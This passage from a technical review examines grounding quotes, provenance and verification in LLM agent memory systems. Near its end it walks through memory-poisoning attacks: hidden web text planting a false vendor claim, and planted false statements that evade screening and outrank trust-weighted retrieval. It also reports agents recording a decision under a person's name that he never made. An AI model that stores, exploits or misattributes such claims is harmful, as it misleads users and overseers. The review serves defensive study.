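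Some systems deliberately remove the speaker. The extraction prompt in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) tells the model to avoid words such as "said" or "asked" and write the underlying fact. If the user wrote "My landlord said the deposit is refundable", that rule would produce "The deposit is refundable", which the user never asserted.

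Memories that combine several turns are the hardest to support with a quote. In a HaluMem conversation that Liu and Zhao examined, Sharon Brown aspires to establish a sports academy and, separately, has a supportive social network. In the stored memory, she is actively building the academy with her network's support. Each half has a plausible supporting quote, but her aspiration is recorded as work under way, and the link between the academy and her network is invented. Even valid memories may need more than one quote, and CogCanvas has only one quote field. Among memories that their cited passages did support, 25 of 107 from LoCoMo and 14 of 94 from HaluMem needed several passages together.

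### What Manufactured Confidence found

*Manufactured Confidence* is the most complete study of what happens when a memory is worded with more certainty than its source. In its main task, an agent decides whether to grant, deny or escalate Alice's request to use a resource. Her true clearance is "viewer", but the memory contains a false remark that she is now an admin.

Kwon, the paper's author, gave the memory products Mem0 and LangMem the remark in five phrasings, and both stored it as a confident fact every time. A control that kept each turn verbatim never stored it that way. When Kwon swapped the extraction model behind Mem0, all four models stored the claim without signs of uncertainty in at least four of the five cases.

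These results are weaker evidence than they appear that the products strip hedges. The paper calls the remarks hedged, but none of the five phrasings contains a hedge. One begins "Just confirming", and another asks the system to "remember that Alice is an administrator now". A faithful record of either would count as "de-hedged". The control was also almost certain to pass, because it stored "user:" in front of each turn and the scoring program accepted that as an attribution. The test does show that the products omit who made the claim and how casually they made it.

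A smaller test of Zep, another memory product, did use real hedges. Across twelve names, Zep never stated "probably an admin" claims as fact, but it did so with "rumor has it" claims 11 times, and it dropped the attribution from attributed claims all 12 times.

The second question was how agents treat such claims. Here Kwon put the false claim directly into the prompt, with no memory system involved. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted:

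| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "A user states" | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Forged "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

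The recurring 81% comes from the mix of requests, so it does not represent five separate measurements. Still, naming a source made little difference, while most hedges sharply reduced wrong grants. The main exception was "reportedly", which four of the five models treated exactly like a flat statement. The newer GPT-5.4 handled hearsay much better, averaging 5% wrong grants across three hearsay phrasings.

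This is a good argument for keeping hedges, which a quote can do. But no version of the prompt paired a confident memory with a hedged quote, as a record like the deposit one would.

### Remedies that keep the speaker's doubt

Kwon tried several remedies. Adding an "unverified" label to Mem0's stored claim reduced wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. An instruction to distrust the memory stopped wrong grants in the access task, but the agents then escalated every request, even when the memory was correct. Giving three of the models a reliable staff directory to consult worked best, with no wrong grants and no needless escalation.

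Only the verbatim store kept the original wording. Sonnet wrongly granted no requests with it, while the other four models still granted 72% of requests. The remark was a plain assertion, so this wasn't quite a failure to read hedges.

The most relevant remedy for extracted memories was to change the extraction prompt to tell the model to keep hedges and attributions. On hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the system still stored the fact in all five cases. Statements the user made confidently stayed confident. The new prompt preserves the speaker's doubt, though not necessarily the exact words.

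Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested a similar instruction on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their test histories contain claims that the user never endorsed, such as a third party's report that the user lives in Seattle. They tried seven extraction prompts on each of seven models. Of the 49 combinations, 48 stored at least some of these claims with too much authority, for example as a fact about the user or a decision the user had made. The other combination stored none of the claims. On average, the systems kept 26.0% of the claims and gave too much authority to 17.8% of all the claims, or about two thirds of those they kept.

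Zhan and colleagues then required the models to store the claim, so that they couldn't appear safe just by forgetting it. The models gave the claim too much authority in 55.8% of cases, which fell to 9.9% when the prompt also asked who had made the claim, how uncertain it was and whether the user had agreed. The models kept about 83% of the claims in both conditions, so the improvement didn't come from storing less.

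Where a record states uncertainty also matters. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two forms, with their source and certainty either in labelled fields or in a bracketed aside, and had models compress them to very few words. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the uncertainty in 30.3% of cases with fields and 14.4% with asides, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the aside longer didn't help. CogCanvas has no field for how sure the speaker was, but one would be easy to add.

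A memory can also lose its support after it enters the store. Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated rewriting and counted how many had changed an event's status, for example from planned or uncertain to real. With Gemma as the writer, the share of memories with a changed status rose from 15.8% at extraction to 78.1% by the fourth round, and with Qwen it rose from 12.0% to 92.6%. The mix of memories also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole rise. A quote attached in the first round would still match the source, but it might no longer support the rewritten memory. If the system edits memories later, checking support only when it first writes the record isn't enough.

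### ProMem: checking a memory against its turn

*Beyond Static Summarization* describes ProMem, a system that tests each memory against its most relevant turn. The test uses RoBERTa-large-MNLI, a fairly small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. If a memory such as "Sarah has a meeting on Sep. 25 at the Oracle office" fails, ProMem tests the meeting, its date and its place separately against the same turn. A language model then revises or discards any part that fails.

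*Beyond Static Summarization* includes an ablation on HaluMem, with results in percent:

| Version | Memory points captured | Accuracy of stored memories | Answers: correct / hallucinated / omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.4 | 94.7 | 63.4 / 17.4 / 19.1 |
| Without the fact check | 80.8 | 93.4 | 60.4 / 21.4 / 18.3 |
| Without the search for missed events | 69.5 | 94.5 | 58.5 / 18.0 / 23.6 |
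| One-pass extraction | 54.0 | 92.6 | 50.6 / 25.1 / 24.3 |

The fact check reduced the share of hallucinated answers by four percentage points, or a little under a fifth, to 17.4%. This is a worthwhile gain and unusually direct evidence that checking whether memories are supported reduces invention at recall. Omissions rose by almost a point, as expected if the check sometimes discards true memories. The accuracy column probably shows HaluMem's less strict target precision, since the same paper lists Mem0 at 86.26%.

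The check flagged 108 of 1,284 items when GPT-4o-mini drafted the memories, and 348 of 2,199 when the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did. There is no count of mistaken flags, but some probably were mistaken, because the entailment model and the language model that settles disputes both work from a single turn. If the user mentions the deposit in turn 11 and writes "They want about $400" in turn 12, neither turn alone supports a memory about a deposit of about $400.

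Splitting a memory into facts creates the opposite risk, that an invented link between true facts goes unchecked. The Boston memory becomes a move and a job, both true, and the invented "because" is no longer tested. ProMem partly addresses this with a separate step that checks links between events against the whole dialogue.

### Eywa: rules instead of entailment

Joshi (2026), in *Eywa*, describes a system that relies on fixed rules. It saves each user turn unchanged before any model extracts facts from it, and a candidate fact $f$ must then pass four checks:

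$$V(f)=V_{\text{support}}\wedge V_{\text{hard}}\wedge V_{\text{subject}}\wedge V_{\text{act}}$$

The first check requires the stored fact to share enough words with the source. The second requires values such as dates, amounts and web addresses to match. The third looks for the fact's subject in the nearby text or among known names, and the fourth tests whether the fact keeps any negation or uncertainty. If the source says "I think the deposit is $400", the stored fact "The deposit is $400" would probably pass the first three checks. Only the fourth could catch the missing "I think", and only if the software recognises that phrase as a hedge.

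In an audit, Eywa rejected 11 of 132 candidate facts, mostly for too little overlap with the source or for invented values. Joshi doesn't report how many rejections were mistakes or how many bad facts got through. The checks on exact values didn't apply to 67.4% of the audited candidates, which contained none. In the memory store behind the main LoCoMo result, only 59 of 2,541 facts contained an exact value.

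Eywa answered 90.2% of LoCoMo's answerable questions correctly when Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the memories and answered the questions. It scored 88.2% on the shorter LongMemEval with GPT-4o. These results are strong, but Joshi didn't run the system without its validator, so we can't tell from them what the validator adds. We can't tell from the breakdown of the 59 LongMemEval failures either. Most were retrieval problems or missing facts, and the breakdown had no category for memories that their sources didn't support.

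### Which errors a checker can catch

Rules work well for catching errors in negation but poorly for errors in hedging and attribution. English has few negation words, so a list can cover nearly all of them, but people hedge and attribute claims in many more ways. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) built word lists and tested them on text that other researchers had annotated. The lists found 94% of negations, 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions. In a separate sample of 200 sentences per task, asking a language model about each sentence raised the share found from 62% to 79% for hedges and from 45% to 60% for attributions.

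A language model doesn't always catch more faults than simple rules do. On 44 real stored memories, 20 of them faulty, the rules in *FACTWASH* caught 95% of the faults, though about a quarter of their flags were false alarms. Claude Sonnet 5 caught half and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 30%, with few or no false alarms. On examples that Kwon had worded to avoid the rules' lists, the rules caught 58% and Haiku caught 92%, so a developer could sensibly run both.

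Added details are harder to catch than the lost qualifications those tests cover. In one labelled set, 27 of 29 faulty memories contained something the source didn't establish. An optional model-based check found only 8 of those 27, with 6 false alarms.

### How much surrounding text a checker needs

The best evidence on context is Liu and Zhao's audit of 400 memories from two extraction pipelines run on LoCoMo and HaluMem conversations. The passages that the extracting model had cited supported only 53.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 47.0% of the HaluMem ones. When Liu and Zhao added up to 12 earlier passages, found by keyword search, the figures rose to 79.5% and 77.0%. So nearly 60% of the memories that had seemed unsupported had good evidence that the model hadn't cited, and roughly a fifth of all memories still lacked support. Language models assigned the labels, and human reviewers agreed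 with 96% of a sample.

The researchers then tested three mid-sized open models as checkers on the 391 memories with settled labels. A useful checker accepts supported memories and rejects the rest. The table shows how often each model accepted either kind, in percent:

| Checker | Text and method | Unsupported memories accepted | Supported memories accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Cited passages | 84.6 | 90.4 |
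| Qwen3 30B | Wider history | 80.8 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | Wider history, relations and qualifications checked | 76.9 | 90.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Cited passages | 66.7 | 83.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Wider history | 76.9 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Wider history, relations and qualifications checked | 59.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Cited passages | 83.3 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wider history | 89.7 | 97.4 |
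| Llama 3.3 70B | Wider history, relations and qualifications checked | 88.5 | 97.4 |

These are poor checkers. Even the best of them, Gemma with the more detailed method, would only reduce the share of unsupported memories in the store from 20% to about 14%, and it would also reject 19 sound memories. A stronger model might do much better, but nobody has run this test on one.

More context helped the checkers recognise sound memories, but it also made Gemma and Llama accept more bad ones, apparently because it contained related facts. In a constructed test, checkers accepted 65% to 88% of false combinations when the history contained facts that could plausibly be combined to form them, and at most 10% when Liu and Zhao replaced those facts with irrelevant passages. A checker for the deposit memory probably needs the full turn, its neighbours, the speaker and the date, but every other remark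 about rent and deposits gives it more material for a false match.

Asking for a more thorough check can also make a model reject sound memories. When the researchers added four further details to verify, all true, Gemma's acceptance of sound memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's barely changed. A system that deletes every memory that fails such a check would lose many sound ones, so it is safer to reword the memory to stay closer to its quote.

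The audit suggests that the support condition in the five-condition product holds for about 50% of memories if the checker reads only the cited text, and about 78% if it also counts evidence from elsewhere in the conversation. If the other four conditions each hold 95% of the time, a quote would protect between 41% and 64% of answers. Even the lower figure may be too high for a system like CogCanvas, because the cited passages in the audit could be longer than a short quote, and a memory could have several.

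## Whether the model follows the quote when it answers

A model can still invent an answer even when a record contains an exact, well-supported quote. The search may not return the record, the model may rely on its training instead, or it may fill in details the quote leaves out. Recent models mostly follow the text in their prompt, so reliance on training is a smaller problem than it used to be. Filling in missing details looks much more serious, though the best evidence on it comes from older models.

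### Getting the quote into the prompt

An's CogCanvas computes embeddings from the rewritten content, not the quote, so an error in the rewrite can prevent the system from retrieving the quote. Suppose the extractor had stored "The rent is $400" beside the user's exact sentence about the deposit. A question about the deposit would match that record less well than it should, and if 15 other records matched better, the model would not receive the sentence that corrects the mistake. CogCanvas combines embeddings with keyword matching, but this helps only if the matching covers the quote.

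Searching by the quote alone has the opposite weakness. "Moved from Sweden 4 years ago" doesn't contain Caroline's name, while the rewritten memory does. A developer could embed the memory and the quote separately and return the record if either one matches, which would require one extra embedding per record.

Changing the search method alone doesn't seem to help much. An repeated the LoCoMo comparison with a second embedding model and with BM25, a standard keyword method. With GPT-4o-mini answering, the records scored 28.5% to 29.9% across all three methods, and verbatim chunks scored 43.1% to 43.8%.

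Getting the right words into the prompt isn't enough either. An counted how many keywords from the reference answers appeared in the retrieved text. CogCanvas retrieved 71.8% of them by following links between records, while chunks with a reranker retrieved 61.6% but led to far more correct answers. An's explanation is that many short records can together contain the keywords without any one of them stating the answer. For example, one record might mention a deposit and another $650, but for a different flat.

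A developer may also store quotes only so that a person can trace a memory to its source, and leave them out of the prompt to save tokens. These quotes can help someone correct the store, but they can't affect the answer. TierMem's original pages can't affect it either whenever its router accepts the summaries.

### When the quote conflicts with the model's training

Suppose the prompt includes a quote in which the user says the deposit isn't due until March, but the model's general knowledge of renting suggests that deposits are due at signing. Researchers study this kind of conflict by giving a model a document that contradicts something it learned in training, then counting how often the answer follows the document. The document in these tests is usually false, so following it is often a mistake, but storing genuine quotes helps only if the model follows them.

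*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which seven models ignored the document about 47% of the time. In a later experiment, models followed the document about 96% of the time. But the later experiment used fluently written passages, while the 2021 researchers had only swapped names in existing ones, which left clues that something was wrong. Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from more convincing documents rather than better models.

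Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each question came with a one-sentence false claim. In one version, the model had already given its own answer earlier in the chat. In two others, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt specified which source to trust. The table shows how often each model followed the claim, in percent:

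| Model | Claim alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

The first column is closest to how a memory system usually calls the model. The second column resembles a chat in which the assistant retrieves the quote about March after telling the user that deposits are due at signing. Models kept their earlier answers more often when the fact was well known. Claude switched to the claim for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the most famous ones. An instruction to use only the supplied text nearly eliminated this tendency, and Mem0's prompt already includes such an instruction.

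Many of these questions involved no real conflict, because the models didn't know the answers. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% correctly and Claude 52%. But the results hold up fairly well on the questions the models did know. When the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 followed the false claim on 98.2% of those questions and Claude on 93.2%, compared with 56.6% for Llama.

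Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, kept only questions that all five of their models could reliably answer unaided. They then had a language model write a plausible document supporting a wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions, the models usually chose the document's answer, except on an older test set whose documents make obviously absurd claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their unaided answers more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models did, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily follow the text in its prompt more closely.

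Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. In a second experiment with realistic tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The model should therefore rarely question an ordinary remark about a deposit, but it might question or correct a true but surprising one, such as a mention of a $4 deposit.

Other research also suggests that surprising text has less influence. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) cites a study in which models were more likely to ignore retrieved text the further it departed from what they had learned in training. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text influences models least on facts that change over time or are in dispute. Jeripity Venkata measured change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata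 entry and found no such effect, but most of those questions were about stable facts.

Much of what people tell an assistant can change, which could be a problem for stored quotes. But a model has usually learned nothing about a particular user's rental deposit, so a quote about it can conflict only with the model's general expectations about renting.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of private facts. The researchers replaced the names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones, keeping the structure the same. All nine models they tested reasoned less well about the fictitious versions, with drops of up to 15.7 points. GPT-OSS-20B also lost 7 points on questions whose answers the text stated outright. However, the models rarely gave the real-world answer instead of the fictitious one. Unfamiliar facts seem to make a text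 harder for a model to use, but mostly not because the model recalls a different fact.

These results fit the LoCoMo study, in which only about 1% of answers contradicted the retrieved memories. When the prompt includes a quote that contains the answer, a recent model will probably follow it.

### Citations attached after the fact

A quote shown beside an answer doesn't prove that the answer came from it, because a model can write a claim from its training and then attach whichever source looks suitable. Researchers call this post-rationalization.

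Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often a model answers from its training instead of the passages it is given. They asked a model a question, gave it five passages, and found a value, typically a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They then replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the model gave the new value, it had used the passages. If it repeated the old one, it had answered from training, because the old value was no longer in the prompt.

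Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from training. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, perhaps because larger models retain more of the answers from training. The rate also depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6% when the new date was two to five years off and 16.3% when the date was more than a century off.

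In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from training still carried a citation. Abbas and colleagues tried to detect these claims with an entailment model, the kind of checker ProMem uses for memories, but it did no better than chance. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the checker gave the claims from training a higher average support score (0.329) than those from the passages (0.214).

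A simple text search for the date in the cited passage would have worked much better. For the same model, the claimed date appeared in the cited passage for none of the 35 claims that came from training and for 96.5% of the 373 that came from the passages. Rejecting every claim whose date was missing from its cited passage would have caught all 35 and wrongly rejected about 13 others.

The search would do so well partly because the researchers had removed the original value. In ordinary use, a claim from training often agrees with the passage. When it does, comparing the two can't show where the claim came from, but the user still gets an answer that matches the source. An invented amount or date that differs from the quote is more harmful, and a search can find it.

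A model can also choose citations by wording more than meaning. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five passages and end each sentence with one citation. They copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, then ran the question again. The original source stayed in the prompt, but the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on web pages.

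In one case, the model first cited an article about Heath Ledger for the claim that he played the Joker. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode that was unrelated to Ledger except for the four added words. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to search for answers did no better.

A memory store offers many chances for this kind of mistake because people return to the same subjects in similar words. If a user discussed deposits on two flats, the model could give the right amount for one and cite the quote about the other. Anyone who checked the answer would find an exact quote that appears to contradict it.

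Both studies used small models that are now fairly old. Current models may cite more carefully, but the rise with model size in the Qwen results is a reason not to assume so.

### When the quote doesn't contain the answer

When no quote contains the answer, as with the deposit's due date, the model has to abstain. In An's test on the 446 LoCoMo questions that the conversations don't answer, GPT-4o refused 15.0% with CogCanvas's records and 6.5% with verbatim chunks. It therefore gave an unsupported answer to at least 85% of the questions, even with quotes in the store. A model judged which responses were refusals, and a human annotator agreed with it on all 50 responses in a sample.

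LoCoMo's unanswerable questions are meant to tempt the model into answering, and the dataset lists a plausible wrong answer, or trap, for them. An interprets the results to mean that verbatim text brings a related fact into the prompt, and the model then asserts that fact as the answer. Suppose the user had mentioned that the deposit on a different flat was due on 1 May. A chunk containing that remark would closely match the question, and the model might answer "1 May". CogCanvas is more likely to have missed the remark, so the model would have less to assert.

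If that is right, the model refuses more often with the records because they omit information, not because they include quotes, and the same omissions lower its accuracy on answerable questions.

A later test is consistent with this explanation. The model refused 4.7% of the questions with chunks, 10.3% with records and 7.0% with both. Using both eliminated 10 of the 25 extra refusals that records alone had produced, and the remaining difference between using both and using chunks alone could be due to chance.

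But verbatim text can't be the whole explanation. The model refused 46.7% of LongMemEval's 30 abstention questions with chunks in the CogCanvas pipeline and 70.0% with plain retrieval, which also stores verbatim chunks. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that how a system selects text matters too. A better search might find more useful passages, but also more that wrongly appear to answer the question.

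The prompt probably also contributed. It includes an instruction to "synthesize a complete answer" but none for missing information. An also mentions removing a rule that discouraged refusal before testing any repairs. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient, and the four models in their study abstained on 15% to 52% of questions, although some refusals may have been unnecessary. HaluMem's memory systems, also with GPT-4o answering, did comparatively well on questions about details that were never mentioned. The 6.5% and 15.0% rates are therefore not a fixed property of the model.

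### The price of more refusals

An tried three ways to make the chunk system refuse more often, all with GPT-4o-mini:

- A score threshold makes the system refuse if even the best retrieved passage gets a low score from the reranker.
- An evidence check asks the model, before it answers, whether the retrieved text contains the answer.
- An answer check lets the model answer first, then asks whether the retrieved text supports what it wrote, and replaces the answer with a refusal if not.

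The results on LoCoMo were as follows, in percent:

| Method | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No repair (two runs) | 10.8 | 43.1 and 44.6 |
| Score threshold of 0.1 | 55.6 | 25.3 |
| Score threshold of 0.2 | 59.2 | 21.9 |
| Score threshold of 0.3 | 63.5 | 17.9 |
| Evidence check | 59.4 | 25.6 |
| Answer check | 58.1 | 22.3 |

The score threshold works poorly because the score measures relevance, and a passage about the deposit is relevant to a question about its due date whether or not it contains the date. The other two methods check whether the passage contains the answer, but they hardly do better. With the evidence check, refusals rose to about 59% and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 19 points. The system lost 146 correct answers and gained 13. Some of the lost answers may have required a small inference, such as working out a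 date from "yesterday", which a strict check could treat as missing evidence.

The trade-off was better on LongMemEval, where the evidence check raised refusals from 53.3% to 93.3% but lowered accuracy on the other questions from 63.2% to 50.2%.

Whether the evidence check is worthwhile depends on how often users ask questions that the store can't answer. Let $u$ be the share of such questions. On the LoCoMo figures, the change in correct responses, in percentage points, is

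$$\Delta = 48.6\,u-19.0\,(1-u),$$

which is positive only if $u$ is above about 0.28. On LongMemEval the break-even point is about 0.25. Unanswerable questions make up 22% of LoCoMo as a whole, so if the check were equally costly on the questions An left out, it would slightly reduce the total number of correct responses.

That calculation treats an invented answer as no worse than an unnecessary refusal. For a question about a lease or a medicine, most people would rather hear "I don't know" than a made-up date. Turning a wrong answer into a refusal also doesn't improve the accuracy figures, and GPT-4o-mini got more than half of the answerable questions wrong before any repair. For high-stakes questions, the evidence check could still be worthwhile.

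An concludes that refusing without losing correct answers remains an open problem. That is true of the methods tested, but GPT-4o-mini both answered the questions and checked the evidence. A current model might be much better at distinguishing a missing date from one it has to work out, and repeating the test with a current model would be more informative than further tuning the threshold.

### Requiring a quote for every claim

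A stricter system could require the answering model to return a list of claims, each with a quote from a retrieved record, and then build the reply only from claims that pass a check. For the deposit question, the model could quote the user's sentence to support "The deposit is about $400", but it would have no suitable quote for "It is due at signing".

A program can enforce much of this. It can reject a claim that has no quote, use a string search to confirm that the quote is in a retrieved record, and require every date or amount in the claim to appear in the quote. The last rule would catch an answer of "$450".

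But, as with Agent Zero Memory's citation lock, the model could cite the sentence about the $400 deposit for the claim about signing. That claim contains no number to compare, so only a check of whether the sentence supports it could reject the citation, and such checks are unreliable. Khan and Bhuyan's results also show the limits of a strict format. They discarded any answer with a sentence that broke the rule of one citation per sentence, but citations in the remaining answers still moved to the altered passages.

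The format can also reject correct answers. A rule that requires a single quote to contain the answer would discard the correct year for Melanie's sunrise, which depends on both her remark and the date of the chat. The system therefore has to let a claim cite several sources, including the date field.

The quote requirement also needs an exception for refusals, because no quote can show, for example, that the user never gave a due date. Requiring a quote for every sentence pushes the model to cite something when it should abstain. Khan and Bhuyan's prompt avoided this by allowing "I don't know" as a complete answer.

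The order of the quote and the claim may also matter, because a language model writes from left to right and a quote can influence a claim only if it comes before it. Putting the quote first should therefore make post-rationalization harder, though a model could still choose a quote to suit an answer it was already likely to give.

Researchers could test this directly on stored memories by editing the evidence, as Abbas and colleagues did. They could leave the claim "The deposit is $400" unchanged, change the amount in its quote to $450, and ask the model about the deposit. Repeating this with the quote before and after the claim would show how often the model follows the quote instead of the claim, and whether the order matters.

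## Whether the quoted source can be trusted

Suppose the memory system later processes the chat in which the assistant answered "$400, due at signing". It can store "The deposit is due at signing" with the assistant's own sentence as the grounding quote. The first four conditions can all hold even though the assistant invented the due date.

A quote proves only that the words appeared in the source. They could have come from the wrong speaker, been false from the start, or since become outdated. Keeping exact words also reduces privacy, which matters most when someone asks the system to forget them.

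### When the assistant is the source

AWS's developer guidance page *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* warns that once a hallucination is stored, every agent that later reads it treats it as fact. An agent that reasons from it produces output consistent with the false premise, and that output can then seem to confirm the premise.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related error in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. In their test histories, the assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all future sales pitches, and the user either accepts or ignores it. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it only if the user accepted the arrangement, and otherwise ask. The researchers tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, with two language models each. When these agents stored a proposal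 the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

Giving the model the exact words didn't fix this. With the whole history in the prompt, four small commercial models handled both versions of a scenario correctly only 3% to 14% of the time. Adding just the text of the assistant's proposals to Mem0's memories made Qwen3.8-Flash carry out 53% of the ignored proposals, up from 26%. A grounding quote that contains a proposal but not the user's response could have the same effect.

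Recording whether the user had accepted a proposal helped DeepSeek-Flash much more, raising the share of scenarios it handled correctly from 7% to 41%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed near zero. In a separate run with reasoning on, DeepSeek got 7% right with the proposals alone and 73% when it also had their status.

*The decision was mine, except I never made it* (Ward, 2026) describes a real case of this kind of error. Ward runs a group of agents that share a store of documents. While reading one agent's reasoning, he noticed a line very close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." He had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had added the claim to the store under his name. Ward corrected the agent, which then fixed the document.

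Ward writes that this has happened several times, and that agents don't question a decision once his name is on it. This is one person's recollection, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. Ward doesn't know how many cases he missed, because he found this one only by watching the agent's reasoning.

A grounding quote could have made the false decision more convincing, since "Phil decided" would be an exact excerpt from a project document. The speaker field prevents this only if it records who wrote the sentence, in this case an agent, rather than the person the sentence names. Software should therefore fill the field from the message's metadata instead of having a model infer it from the text. The system could also require a decision attributed to a person to include a quote from that person's own message. Ward had written no such message, so the memory would have failed the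 check.

### Rules about who can establish a fact

Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, turn this idea into fixed rules. A language model proposes facts, and ordinary code decides whether to accept them based on where they came from:

| Source | Trust level | Can set a missing value | Can replace an existing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message, tool result or code change | 3 | Yes | Yes |
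| Document | 2 | Yes | Only if no level 3 source supports it |
| Assistant message or tool call | 1 | No | No |

Under these rules, the system would at most add the assistant's "due at signing" to a list of unconfirmed values, which it never retrieves. The value would become a usable fact only if a more trusted source later gave the same date.

In a simulated coding project, 67 questions concerned facts that an outdated document or the assistant had contradicted. GPT-4.1 mini answered 62 correctly with LEDGER and 31 with the whole history in its prompt. But Islam and colleagues wrote both the system and the test, and both assume the same ranking of sources. The result therefore shows that the rules work if the ranking is right, but not whether it is.

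LEDGER's rule gives the wrong result in the deposit example. The user's "about $400" has trust level 3 and the lease has level 2, so LEDGER would reject the lease's $450, even though the user said to check the lease. A better rule would let certain documents outrank a user's recollection, or give less weight to a statement that the user hedged.

Excluding the assistant's words would also lose useful information. On 210 LongMemEval questions, LEDGER alone scored 41.0% overall and only 3% on questions about something the assistant had said. When Islam and colleagues added a search over the original turns, those scores rose to 74.8% and 97%. It therefore makes sense to require user or document text for facts about the user, decisions and permissions, but to accept assistant text as a record of what the assistant said. For example, a quote from the assistant can support the memory "The assistant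 said the deposit was due at signing."

A record of agreement needs quotes from both speakers, because "Yes, do that" is unclear without the proposal before it. Even then, people often agree without saying so. Chen, Chen and colleagues examined real conversations and found that users implicitly accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals and didn't take up another 24.3%. The agents they tested responded similarly to implicit acceptance and to no response. Requiring explicit agreement would be safer, but the assistant would have to ask about many things the user had already accepted.

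### Planted false statements

Memory poisoning means deliberately placing false information where an agent will read and store it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which a web page contains hidden text naming a company as the official provider of emergency travel bookings. Human visitors can't see the text, but an assistant reads it, stores the claim as a fact, and recommends the company a month later when the user's flight is cancelled.

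A grounding quote would preserve a planted sentence word for word, which might make someone checking the record trust the sentence more, unless the record also showed that it came from an unknown website.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested how much damage false statements can do when they contain no instructions to the model. The statements made up about 1.2% of the stored text and cut accuracy on 120 LongMemEval questions from 85.0% to 30.0%, even with a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5, writing the answers. A screening system that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test rejected none of the 360 false statements, because screening checks for suspicious wording and a false statement can be worded exactly like a true one.

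The memory system in that study, Aegis, also ranks search results partly by how trusted their source is. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score of a passage is

$$\text{score}=w_s\cdot\text{similarity}+w_t\cdot\text{trust},$$

where trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources. An untrusted passage therefore ranks above a trusted one if its similarity to the question is higher by more than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$. With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, that margin is 0.175. The planted statements had an advantage of 0.32, so the defence did almost nothing, and accuracy was 31.7%.

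Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544 and raised accuracy to 47.5%. But the new weights also pushed out genuine information, cutting accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2% when Karunanidhi labelled the true evidence as untrusted and planted nothing. The model abstained in 96% of its answers in that test instead of inventing something. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the prompt can come from untrusted sources, which would leave room for a genuine email or web page, but hasn't tested this.

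### Showing source labels and enforcing them

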